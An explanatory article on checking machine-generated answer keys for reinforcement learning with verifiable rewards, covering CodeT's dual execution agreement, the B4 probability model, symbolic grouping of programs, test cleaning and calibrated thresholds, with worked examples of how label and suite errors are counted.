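# Checking synthetic answer keys by agreement between solutions and tests

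## Why synthetic answer keys need checking, and how their error is counted

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method well because software can compare a final answer with a stored one or run a submitted program on test data. Each problem needs an answer key, meaning whatever determines whether an answer counts as right.

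Older training sets took their answer keys from contest organisers and programming websites. Language models now write many of the problems, and no person has worked out the answers to those. Developers therefore use agreement filters, which keep a key only if separately produced artifacts agree on it, for instance if several programs return the same output. Some wrong keys still pass, and their share of the kept items is the filter's residual error. The same dataset can have a residual error of 5% or 66%, depending on the unit counted.

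### How a wrong key reaches the model

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training problems automatically, describes the training loop, in which the model produces a group of answers to each question drawn. The question's verifier returns a reward of 1 or 0 for each answer, and the procedure then updates the model to favour the answers that earned a 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker error, give a common version of the update, which scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, those two score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

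This arithmetic uses the key's answer even when it is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12 but the key holds 15, and seven attempts reach 12 while one reaches 15. The wrong attempt scores about +2.6 and each right one about −0.4, so the update pushes the model away from the correct solution. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems whose keys were all wrong. It scored 8.5 to 10 points below the same model trained on correct keys.

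A wrong key differs from a faulty checker, a distinction Zhu and Kang also make. A faulty checker might reject "0.5" because the correct key is "1/2", and an engineer can often fix this for all problems at once. A wrong key affects only one problem, and finding it requires solving that problem independently.

### Problems that arrive without an answer

*rStar-Coder* (2025), a Microsoft project, built a training set of contest-style programming problems. It started from 37,754 problems by human experts and had a model write 1,565,632 new ones from them. The new problems came with no tests and no accepted solution, and some were possibly unsolvable. Writing legal inputs for such a problem is fairly easy, but giving the correct output for each input requires solving the problem.

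Generation is also cheap. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) reports 37,484 command-line tasks at about five cents each, and nobody will pay an expert to solve every one at that price. Its pipeline keeps a task only if the stored solution passes the task's verifier and the instructions or workspace reveal everything the verifier tests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes a looser check for 4,417 synthetic tasks. An agent writes the task, a function that solves it and a function that verifies the result. If the solution fails, the agent edits either function until it passes. This shows that the agent's two functions agree, but they would also agree if the agent had misread the task in the same way in both.

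### The parts of a key, on one small problem

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose between programs when the tests are unreliable. It uses the problem "return the sum of a and b", with four generated programs and five generated tests, two of which are wrong. The programs and numbers below are made up to reproduce the paper's pattern of which programs pass which tests.

| Program | (1, 2) → 3 | (0, 0) → 0 | (2, 2) → 4 | (4, 1) → 4 | (3, 2) → 6 |
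|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| b + a | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| a × b | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| always 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

A test case pairs an input with its expected output, which is called the test label. In the test case (1, 2) → 3, the label is 3. The last two labels in the table are wrong, since 4 + 1 and 3 + 2 both make 5. The four programs are candidate solutions, which are samples from a model whose correctness is unknown. A reference solution is one that people accept as correct, usually because a person wrote it and it passed an online judge (a website that runs programs against hidden tests). The five test cases form a test suite, which is the answer key for this problem. For a mathematics question, the key is usually a single final answer.

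The grid of passes and failures is called the passing matrix, and many filters use nothing else. The matrix can be misleading. Multiplication passes four tests and addition only three, so choosing the program with the most passes would give the wrong one.

### Three families of filter

One family of methods runs sampled programs against sampled tests. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) samples the programs and tests from the same model, runs every program on every test, and favours large groups of programs that pass the same large set of tests. The DeepSeek and terminal-task pipelines are the smallest case, with one solution and one verifier.

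Another family of methods creates test labels by comparing solvers' outputs with one another. The rStar-Coder pipeline samples 16 solutions from one reasoning model and runs them all on at least 50 inputs. It accepts the outputs if at least 60% of the solutions agree across the entire set, or 40% for problems derived from hard originals. This relies on the assumption that correct solutions produce the same outputs while wrong ones fail in different ways. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on synthetic contest problems, takes the vote separately on each input. In mathematics, the vote is on the final answer.

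People can also run a spot audit, checking a random sample of what an automatic filter kept. The audit corrects only the sampled items, and its main use is to estimate the error rate in the rest. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 verdicts of a model they used as a judge, found no errors, and concluded with 95% confidence that the judge's true error rate was at most 3%. A judge with a 3% error rate would give 100 correct verdicts in a row only about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power 100 is 0.048).

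### Choosing a candidate and certifying it

A filter that picks one candidate and stores it as correct produces a selected solution, which some papers call the golden solution. Picking the best of several candidates is much easier than certifying that the pick is right. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Chen and colleagues raised the share of correct picks from 47.0% to 65.8% with CodeT, their selection method. That is a large gain for a selector, but as a source of answer keys the same method would have stored a wrong program for about a third of the problems. On the harder CodeContests problems, it raised the share of correct picks from 0.7% to only 2.1%. No selector could have done well there, because for 86% of the problems none of the 1,000 sampled programs was correct.

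Theoretical work on selection tends to set aside the case where no candidate is correct. In *B4*, Chen and colleagues assume that at least one candidate is correct, because selection would otherwise be pointless. That assumption is reasonable for someone who must submit one program, but a dataset builder can't make it. Multiplication still wins if the two adding programs are removed from the table.

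A certifying filter must therefore be able to discard a problem entirely. rStar-Coder does this with a threshold, and kept 380,560 of its synthetic problems, a yield (the share of generated problems that survive) of 24%. The strict form of X-Coder's procedure splits the tests in half and discards the problem unless the same program scores highest on both halves. Discarding problems helps only to the extent that wrong top-scoring programs look weaker than correct ones. In the table, the wrong program scores higher than the correct one, addition, so a stricter pass mark would discard addition first.

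### Five errors that papers often merge

A wrong test label is the smallest unit of error: (4, 1) → 4 is one.

Error can also be counted by the number of suites with at least one wrong label, and how much harm such a suite does depends on the reward. If a program must pass every test to get any reward, a single wrong label denies the reward to every correct program. Wu and colleagues instead use the fraction of tests passed as the reward. They argue that a wrong label then only shifts the score, and that the shift partly cancels because all attempts in a group are scored on the same suite. It cancels when every attempt fails the same tests because of wrong labels. In the table, the correct program, addition, scores 0.6 and the wrong one, multiplication, scores 0.8, so the wrong program still gets the higher reward. Wu and colleagues concede that their argument does not cover errors that depend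 on the solution.

X-Coder uses selected solutions for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a stored text, and voted tests for reinforcement learning. A wrong solution therefore harms the fine-tuning. Either the solution or the tests can be wrong while the other is right.

Some tasks, such as "Return two numbers whose sum is s", have many right answers, and a key that lists only one rejects the rest. When Zhu and Kang rechecked a set of model answers that earlier researchers had marked wrong, 9.0% of the items had keys that omitted valid answers. Vague instructions have the same effect in software tasks, where tests may require a name or behaviour that the instructions never mention. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a training set drawn from real software repositories, and finds that the tests reject a correct fix in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks.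 Each of those verdicts required a concrete alternative fix that the tests rejected, though the two model families doing the audit disagreed on 128 of them. Keys of human origin evidently have this problem too. A vote among solvers can fail on such tasks in two ways. Correct solvers may disagree, in which case the filter drops a usable problem, or they may all follow one convention, in which case the key rejects every other correct answer.

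The last error is a test suite whose labels are all correct but which is too weak to catch wrong programs. A suite holding only (0, 0) → 0 and (2, 2) → 4 has correct labels, but a program that wrongly multiplies its inputs still passes. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general point that failing a check is evidence that a solution is wrong, while passing shows only that the checks found no fault. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reports that MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while its extended version has about 105. Zhang stresses that this error is persistent, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time the model produces it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that drawing samples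 until one passes can't lower the chance that a wrong program passes, which caps the accuracy of anything chosen that way. Agreement about labels doesn't help either, since the solvers can all agree on the correct label for every test in a suite that multiplication still passes.

Wrong labels mostly cause correct programs to fail, while weak test suites mostly let wrong ones pass, so the two errors can offset each other in an average. *CodeAssay* (2026), a programming benchmark, audited and repaired its test suites and then regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9.0%), but the overall pass rate barely moved because 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

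### From label error to suite error

Wu and colleagues measured an error rate of 5.27% for voted test labels on problems with known answers. At that rate, if each suite has 20 tests and errors are independent, the probability that a suite has no wrong labels is 0.9473^20, or about 0.34, so about 66% of suites contain at least one. If errors cluster completely, so that the labels in a suite are either all wrong or all right, only 5.27% of suites are affected.

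Both cases average 20 × 0.0527 = 1.05 wrong labels per suite, but they differ in how many wrong labels fall in the same suite. The share of suites affected is 1.05 divided by the average number of wrong labels in an affected suite.

| Average wrong labels in an affected suite | Suites affected |
|---|---|
| 1.6 (independent errors) | 66% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 20 (complete clustering) | 5.27% |

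Wrong labels probably cluster somewhat, since misreading a problem statement makes many labels wrong at once. If errors were independent, 93% of 50-test suites would contain at least one wrong label at the same label error rate. Adding tests is the natural way to strengthen a weak suite, but each added test could also have a wrong label.

The error rate for selected solutions also depends on whether it is counted by test or by task. Wu and colleagues report an error rate of 7.85% for their selected solutions, which is the share of tests failed across 500 problems with 20 true tests each. Counted by task, 15% of the solutions were wrong because they failed at least one test. The failures were heavily clustered, with each wrong solution failing about half of its tests on average. If failures had been independent at the same rate, about 80% of the solutions would have been wrong.

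Error can also be counted per reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that used the majority answer among the model's own attempts as the key. At the start, only 37% of the keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely match a wrong key and so correctly receive 0. The other 8% of rewards went to correct answers that didn't match the key and wrong answers that did.

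## Dual execution agreement: sampled programs against sampled tests

CodeT uses tests generated by a model to choose among programs from the same model. Chen and colleagues named its selection rule dual execution agreement, and later work on choosing between programs often reuses the rule or compares new methods against it. CodeT returns a program even when agreement is weak, so using it to accept or reject answer keys requires an additional rule.

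### The procedure

1. Sample the programs. The model reads a function header and a description of the problem, and writes the function, 100 times per problem on HumanEval.
2. Sample the tests from the same model with a different prompt. The prompt puts the placeholder "pass" where the function's code would go, adds a comment asking for a check of the function's correctness, and ends with "assert", the word that opens a test in Python. The model completes the line with an input and an expected output. CodeT takes up to five tests from each of 100 samples, so a problem can have 500.
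3. Run every program on every test.
4. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group of programs, together with the tests they pass, is a consensus set.
5. Score each consensus set by multiplying its number of programs by its number of tests.
6. Return any program from the set with the highest score.

The scheme follows RANSAC, a 1981 method for fitting a model to noisy data. To fit a line to scattered points, RANSAC draws two points at random, counts how many others lie near the line through them, repeats this many times and keeps the line with the most nearby points. In CodeT, a program and a test that it passes take the place of the two points. CodeT scores the pair by the number of program-test pairs in the same consensus set. With only a few hundred programs, a computer can list every set instead of drawing pairs at random.

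Chen and colleagues define the score as the number of programs times the number of tests they pass, but in their experiments they used the square root of the number of programs. They regard an extra passed test as better evidence than an extra program that behaves the same way. Under the original definition, one program that passes five tests and five programs that pass one test both score 5. With the square root, the single program still scores 5, but the five programs score about 2.2.

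### The addition problem, scored

*B4* scores the passing matrix for "return the sum of a and b". The matrix's four programs and five tests form three consensus sets.

| Programs in the set | Number of programs | Tests passed | Product | With the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, b + a | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4.2 |
| a × b | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| always 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Addition has the higher product because two programs support it, even though multiplication passes more tests. If the model had written only one addition program, addition would score 3 against multiplication's 4, and CodeT would return a wrong program even though the pool contained a correct one. Even with both addition programs, addition is only slightly ahead when the square root is used.

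### Two assumptions

CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, given the problem. It also assumes that wrong programs are often diverse, so two of them are very unlikely to agree by chance, that is, to pass the same set of generated tests.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) gives an example where the second assumption holds. The task is to count passengers over 60, and each passenger's record is a string with the age in its 12th and 13th characters. Three programs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct read those characters and behaved identically. Three from CodeGen, a weaker model from Salesforce, read the wrong characters, each in a different place. The three correct programs would therefore form one group, while each wrong program would be in a group by itself.

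The first assumption is nearly true by construction, since each sample is drawn separately, but samples can still share a mistake. If a model misreads a problem in 70% of its draws, about 70% of its programs will follow the misreading, and many of its tests may too, even though no draw influenced another. The method's reliability therefore depends on the second assumption, which fails when a problem is easy to misread in one particular way.

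In *B4*, a Bayesian analysis of CodeT that relies on similar assumptions, Chen and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass wrong tests. With five models on HumanEval, the rate was close to zero for most problems. They concede that it can rise when a model misinterprets a problem, because the wrong tests may then match what the wrong programs do.

### Results with the models of 2022

Chen and colleagues tested five models. The results below are for the strongest, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which is far behind current models. APPS is a collection of problems from coding websites, at three difficulty levels.

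| Benchmark | Programs sampled per problem | Correct first choice without CodeT | With CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| MBPP | 100 | 58.1% | 67.7% |
| APPS, introductory | 50 | 27.2% | 34.6% |
| APPS, interview | 50 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| APPS, competition | 50 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.1% |

At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of the HumanEval problems, so CodeT passed over a correct program on about a quarter of the problems. Both halves of the score contributed, since ranking groups only by their number of programs gave 55.9% and only by tests passed gave 58.4%. With code-cushman-001, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model, ranking by tests alone gave 29.9%, below the 33.5% the model reached without selection.

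Bad tests are a likely reason. Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's solution on every generated test and counted a test as correct if that solution passed. They call a test "toxic" if the benchmark's solution fails it but at least one generated program passes. A wrong test that no program passes is harmless, because it adds nothing to any group's score. Both wrong tests in the addition problem are toxic, and multiplication gains a point from each. The three OpenAI models wrote proportionally fewer toxic tests than the open models CodeGen and InCoder, and they also gained more from CodeT on HumanEval.

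The four weaker models scored higher when tests from code-davinci-002 replaced their own. On HumanEval, code-cushman-001 rose from 44.5% to 47.1% and CodeGen from 36.7% to 47.7%. On MBPP, InCoder rose from 34.4% to 50.3%. The gains may reflect better tests, but also more of them, since CodeGen had generated about 56 usable tests per problem and code-davinci-002 about 391. Shared mistakes may also have been rarer because the programs and tests came from different models. The experiment can't separate these effects.

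Trusted tests can help more than generated ones. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added one genuine input-output example to each problem statement. On CodeContests, CodeT then chose a correct program for 3.2% of the problems. Discarding the programs that failed the genuine example and choosing at random among the rest gave 9.9%, and combining the two methods gave 9.6%. They attribute the lack of further gain to poor generated tests. The generated tests were more useful on the introductory APPS problems, where CodeT scored 47.3%, filtering by the genuine example scored 43.6%, and the combination scored 49.6%. A problem invented by a model has no genuine example unless someone solves it.

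### When the wrong group wins

Code-cushman-001 generated a correct program for about 127 of the 164 HumanEval problems, but for 53 of these, CodeT's top group did not contain one. CodeT therefore failed on roughly two in five of the problems it could have solved. Chen and colleagues read through the 53 cases and attributed 20% of them to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, corner cases the tests didn't cover and missing import statements. They attributed the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

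They also print the counts for six problems, three where CodeT chose correctly and three where it didn't. The scores here come from applying the square-root formula to those counts.

| Problem | Top group | Score | Competing group | Score | Top group correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below_zero | 79 programs, 248 tests | 2,204 | 6 programs, 255 tests | 625 | yes |
| below_threshold | 61 programs, 218 tests | 1,703 | 30 programs, 226 tests | 1,238 | yes |
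| remove_vowels | 31 programs, 170 tests | 947 | 41 programs, 147 tests | 941 | yes |
| prime_length | 20 programs, 205 tests | 917 | 9 programs, 222 tests | 666 | no |
| minSubArraySum | 16 programs, 102 tests | 408 | 7 programs, 96 tests | 254 | no |
| sort_array | 4 programs, 138 tests | 276 | 3 programs, 158 tests | 274 | no |

The ambiguous problem is sort_array, which asks for a list in ascending order if "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd and in descending order if it is even. The author meant the first value plus the last, but four programs added up every value in the list. For the list 1, 3, 4, the intended sum is 5, so the order is ascending, while the other reading gives 8 and reverses the list. The wrong reading won by 276 to 274. It is a reasonable reading, and a second model or a person could easily read the phrase the same way.

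In prime_length, where the task is to check whether a string's length is prime, the 20 programs in the top group treated 1 as a prime. The correct group passed 17 more tests but ranked lower because it had only nine programs.

The minSubArraySum problem asks for the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. The wrong programs restart the running total whenever it turns negative, which is the right step for finding the largest sum. They outnumber the correct programs and also pass more tests, so no weighting of the two counts would have ranked the correct group first.

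The weighting does decide the result for remove_vowels, where 41 programs mishandle capital letters. The plain product, which is the formula in CodeT's definition, gives the wrong group 6,027 points and the correct group 5,270. Only the square-root weighting puts the correct group ahead, by less than 1%.

Later models have the same difficulty on problems that are hard for them. In *B4*, Chen and colleagues reran CodeT with DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. On HumanEval problems where the model wrote both correct and wrong programs, CodeT picked a correct one 79.2% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a random pick. On those problems where fewer than half the programs were correct, CodeT was only slightly better than chance, at 30.6% compared with 24.7%. These harder problems are valuable for training because the model can still learn from them.

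### Grouping programs without tests

Programs in the same consensus set can still behave differently on an input that no test covers. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the generated tests with symbolic execution, which runs a program on variables that stand for any legal input. A solver then searches for a concrete input on which two programs give different results. If it finds one, the programs go into different groups. If the time limit passes first, the method treats them as equivalent. The method then returns a program from the largest group.

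One example problem asks for the largest product obtainable from some of the numbers in a list. All ten sampled programs passed the examples in the problem statement, but the solver found that for the list [0, 0, −1] the first program returned the correct answer, 0, and the second returned 1. The programs ended up in four groups, and all seven in the largest group were correct.

Cho and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, drawing ten programs per problem. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more hidden tests, a random program was correct 75.4% of the time and the selected program 82.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, the corresponding figures were 56.5% and 64.7%. CodeT, selecting from the same programs, averaged 79.3% on HumanEval+ and 61.1% on LiveCodeBench.

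Much of this advantage comes from removing programs that fail the problem statement's public examples before the symbolic search begins. Without this step, the method averaged 78.1% and 60.7%, slightly below CodeT, and the number of LiveCodeBench cases in which the largest group was mostly wrong rose from 78 to 151. Symbolic execution can show that two programs differ, but not which one solves the problem correctly. Public examples help identify the correct program, but newly generated problems usually lack trustworthy examples.

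Cho and colleagues also found that in 505 of 8,969 cases with at least two correct programs in the pool (5.63%), the largest group was mostly wrong, or it contained a correct program but a wrong one represented it. That figure isn't an error rate for answer keys, because it leaves out every problem with one correct program or none. For Llama 3.1 8B on LiveCodeBench, such failures occurred in 3.25% of these cases, yet the method's choice from ten programs was wrong on 74% of all the problems. The method also needs programs written as functions with typed inputs, so Cho and colleagues excluded 611 of LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems because those 611 use raw text input.

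### Using the selected program to judge the tests

A dataset for reinforcement learning needs tests more than it needs a program. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh et al., 2026) uses dual execution agreement to clean those tests. A model writes test outlines, each with an input but no expected output. It completes each outline several times, and the most common completion becomes the test. The model also writes programs, questions itself about possible faults in each, and revises them. The method then uses CodeT's score, with the square root, to select one program, and keeps only the tests that this program passes.

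They tried this with three models on two sets of Python problems, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP. A test counts as valid if it runs without error against the benchmark's own solution. They reported the first three columns of figures, and the last is calculated from those figures.

| Problems and model | Valid before | Valid after | Valid tests kept | Invalid tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5-mini | 72% | 86% | 95% | about 40% |
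| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 76% | 91% | 91% | about 29% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma | 51% | 90% | 90% | about 10% |
| LBPP, GPT-5-mini | 77% | 84% | 96% | about 61% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 73% | 88% | 93% | about 34% |
| LBPP, Gemma | 53% | 84% | 89% | about 19% |

Between 9% and 16% of the tests the filter keeps are thus invalid. As an example of how the last column is calculated, 100 of GPT-5-mini's tests for LBPP would include 77 valid and 23 invalid ones. The filter keeps 96% of the valid tests, or 74. These make up 84% of the tests it keeps, so it keeps 88 in total, including 14 of the 23 invalid ones, which is more than half.

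Gemma, the weakest of the three models, wrote by far the most invalid tests, and the filter caught most of them. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer, but they were harder to catch. This may be because a weak model makes many careless mistakes that its programs don't repeat, while a stronger model's mistakes are more often misreadings that its programs share. Taherkhani and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they acknowledge that their method can fail when several wrong outputs are consistent with one another.

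They sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. Of these, 28 required behaviour that the problem did not specify, and 19 called a library function incorrectly. Another 15 came from misunderstanding what the function should do, 12 from misreading an edge case, and 12 from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. A program is unlikely to repeat a test's bad library call, but it could well share a misunderstanding or resolve an ambiguity in the same way. The last three causes, where this could happen, account for 39 of the 100 tests.

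All the invalid tests in the table must come from problems where the selected program was wrong. A correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one, so the resulting suite has no wrong labels. This is the clustered case described earlier, in which label errors damage fewer suites. The suite and the selected program also can't be used to check each other afterwards, because a test was kept only if the program passed it.

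Most of the improvement came from the agreement step. When Taherkhani and colleagues removed the repeated completions and the self-questioning, and let Qwen3-Coder write tests and programs in the ordinary way, the agreement step still raised the share of valid tests from 62% to 86% on BigCodeBench-Hard and from 54% to 89% on LBPP. In the full method, filtering reduced the share of deliberately planted bugs that the tests caught by at most two percentage points.

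### From ranking programs to keeping keys

To filter answer keys with CodeT, the symbolic method or the test-cleaning method, a dataset builder has to add a threshold and discard the problems that fall below it.

A selector's accuracy doesn't determine how many wrong answer keys remain after filtering by score. Suppose a selector is right on 65.8% of problems, as CodeT was on HumanEval, and a threshold keeps the half with the highest scores. The share of kept keys that are wrong could be anywhere from zero, if the scores separate right from wrong perfectly, to 68%, if every wrong key scores above every right one. Selection only requires ranking the programs within one problem correctly, but a threshold compares scores across problems, and a method can be good at the first and bad at the second.

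In the six problems with printed counts, the score separates correct selections from wrong ones better than the lead over the second-placed group, another natural measure of confidence. A score threshold of 930 would keep the three correct selections and reject the three wrong ones, although the scores for remove_vowels and prime_length are only 30 points apart. The wrong group for minSubArraySum leads by 61% and the correct group for below_threshold by 38%, so requiring a 50% lead would keep the wrong key and reject the right one. Chen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and six are far too few to set a threshold.

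In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) sample 64 programs and 64 tests for each problem. They drop tests on which many programs crash or give widely differing outputs, since such tests often contain illegal inputs. They then group the programs by their outputs and accept the problem only if some group holds a large enough share of them. A usable threshold for that share has to come from problems whose answers are known, so they set it using problems with trusted tests.

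Zhou and colleagues set the threshold to guarantee, with 90% confidence, an average risk of at most 0.2, where risk is the chance that three programs drawn at random are all wrong. A refused problem counts as zero risk in that average. With the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP, the method had to refuse about 30% of the problems, so the average risk among those it accepted could be as high as 0.2 divided by 0.7, or 0.29. Because this risk measures whether the model can solve a problem within three attempts, a dataset builder would need to replace it with the chance that the stored key is wrong and calibrate the threshold again.

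On the same problems, only 31.5% of refusals were justified under a rule that took the generated tests at face value, compared with 48.9% under the full method. About half of the problems the full method refused were therefore within the model's ability, and a dataset builder would lose them.

Two other recent papers calibrate in similar ways. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a rule for accepting or rejecting the top-ranked program, with a threshold set on one part of the labelled data and checked on another (cross-validation). *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) pools programs from two models before grouping them, and studies refusal under strict limits on false positives.

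A low false positive rate can still leave many wrong keys, because it is usually measured as a share of the wrong answers rather than of the accepted ones. If the selected program is wrong for 900 of 1,000 hard problems, a filter with a false positive rate of 5% accepts 45 wrong programs. If it also accepts 55 of the 100 correct ones, 45% of its keys are wrong. Sharma and David, who group programs by symbolic execution and refuse to answer when the groups are too varied, report a false positive rate of 0.02%. They count a program as correct if it passes a minimum percentage of unit tests, so a program that fails some tests could still count as correct, which would be too lenient for an answer key.

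Calibration also depends on the new problems resembling the ones used to set the threshold, which Zhou and colleagues state as a condition of their guarantee. When they set the threshold on MBPP and applied it to HumanEval, performance didn't fall significantly, but people wrote both benchmarks. Problems written by a model may be ambiguous or impossible more often, and a threshold set on human problems would then let through more wrong keys than the guarantee allows.

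## What probability models say agreement can prove

A passing matrix alone is not enough to determine which programs are right. In the addition problem, the matrix would look the same whichever consensus set contained the right programs and passed the right tests, so "always 4" fits it as well as addition does. Choosing between the sets requires assumptions about how often wrong programs pass right tests and wrong tests. This also applies to methods such as *ACES* (2026), which offers a provable criterion for telling informative tests from misleading ones using only the matrix.

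Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion than agreement, because if two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses this to prove that the chance that two sampled programs disagree is at most twice the chance that one sampled program is wrong. If samples disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%. The disagreement rate gives no upper limit on the error rate, because programs that all make the same mistake never disagree.

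### The B4 model

In *B4*, Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about a problem with sampled programs and tests.

1. All right programs behave alike. They pass every right test and fail every wrong one.
2. Programs and tests are independent random draws, as CodeT also assumes.
3. Whether a program passes a test depends only on whether that program is right and whether that test is right.

Four numbers then describe the problem. The last column gives the paper's default simulation values, which Chen and colleagues based on measurements of CodeGen's output on HumanEval.

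| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| θx | chance that a sampled program is right | 0.2 |
| θy | chance that a sampled test is right | 0.3 |
| θ1 | chance that a wrong program passes a right test | 0.4 |
| θ0 | chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test | 0.1 |

The third assumption is the least realistic. It treats a wrong program's results on different tests as independent, so that failing one test has no bearing on the next. A real wrong program often contains a single mistake that determines its results on many tests, and another program with the same mistake will pass and fail the same ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the dependent case to later research.

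Given the assumptions, Bayes' theorem shows how to compare the consensus sets. Suppose that one set holds the right programs and the right tests. The probability of that supposition, given the matrix, is proportional to

θ1^n1 (1 − θ1)^(m1 − n1) × θ0^n0 (1 − θ0)^(m0 − n0) × θx^nx (1 − θx)^(N − nx) × θy^ny (1 − θy)^(M − ny)

Here N and M are the numbers of programs and tests, and the set contains nx of the programs and ny of the tests. Running each program outside the set on each test inside it gives m1 results, of which n1 are passes. Running the same programs on the tests outside the set gives m0 results, of which n0 are passes. The first two factors measure how well the supposition explains the matrix, and the other two measure how plausible it was beforehand.

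The four rates are unknown and differ from problem to problem, so the formula can't be used directly. B4 replaces each factor by its average over a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain rate between 0 and 1. Each average is proportional to a Beta function, which for whole numbers is B(a, b) = (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!. The score of a consensus set is the product of four of them:

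B(n1 + 1, m1 − n1 + 1) × B(n0 + 1, m0 − n0 + β) × B(nx + α, N − nx + 1) × B(ny + α, M − ny + 1)

The first factor treats all values of θ1 as equally likely. A large β in the second factor assumes that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. A large α in the last two factors favours large sets, much as CodeT does.

Chen and colleagues set α and β to 10 and calculate scores of 1.20 × 10^−12 for addition, 1.15 × 10^−13 for multiplication and 1.24 × 10^−15 for "always 4". Addition scores about ten times as high as multiplication, a much wider margin than CodeT's 6 to 4. If we treat the scores as relative probabilities, addition gets 91%.

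Deleting one of the two addition programs reverses the result. By the same formula, multiplication then leads by 44 to 1 and gets a probability of 97%, which is higher than the right answer got before the deletion. If addition is right, the programs outside its set have passed wrong tests in three of four pairings, which is very unlikely under the model because β is large. With so few programs, other settings could change the outcome, but the example shows that a mistaken assumption about how wrong programs behave can produce a high posterior probability.

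Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the gap between B4's posterior probability and the true one. The gap is at most twice a weighted sum of the errors in the four assumed distributions, divided by the probability of the observed matrix. If the distributions are exactly right, the gap is zero. But any particular matrix of 100 programs and 100 tests is extremely improbable, so dividing by its probability makes the bound too large to guarantee much when the distributions are even slightly off.

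The main experiments used values of β from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which imply that a wrong program passes a wrong test less than once in 10,000 tries on average. The default rate in the simulations is one in ten. Both can be reasonable, because the rate is close to zero on most problems but can rise on problems that a model misreads, which are the ones where an answer key most needs checking.

B4 selects correct programs more often than CodeT. On problems where some but fewer than half of the programs were correct, its three settings scored 10% to 12% higher on average, in relative terms. The largest gain was on competition-level APPS problems, where the share of correct selections rose from 16.0% to 24.0%.

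*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed selection rules, including B4, can become less accurate while the model that writes the programs and tests is being trained. It therefore resets B4's α and β before each training step, using ten problems with known answers. Ten problems may be enough to choose settings, but they can't establish a low error rate. Even if all ten selections were right, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

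### What more tests and more programs do

The simplest selection rule picks the program that passes the most tests. Chen and colleagues prove that its accuracy approaches 1 as the number of correct tests grows and approaches 0 as the number of incorrect programs grows.

The second result is due to chance. Suppose there are 30 tests and nine are right, as the defaults imply. A right program passes exactly nine. A wrong one passes 5.7 on average (nine times 0.4 plus 21 times 0.1), but has an 8.6% chance of passing nine or more. The chance that no wrong program reaches nine is 49% with eight wrong programs and below 0.1% with 80. Sampling more programs therefore makes it more likely that at least one wrong program at least matches the right ones, even though the share of right programs stays the same.

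Results on real problems fit this. Among HumanEval problems where CodeGen wrote both right and wrong programs, choosing the program that passed the most tests gave a right answer 28.6% of the time, compared with 32.5% for choosing at random. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, choosing by tests passed did better than choosing at random, 57.8% to 39.2%, probably because that model wrote better tests.

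In practice, sampling more tests adds wrong ones as well as right ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this still helps, using the same four rates. For one right and one wrong program, the right one is certain to win in the limit if and only if

θy (1 − θ1) > (1 − θy) θ0

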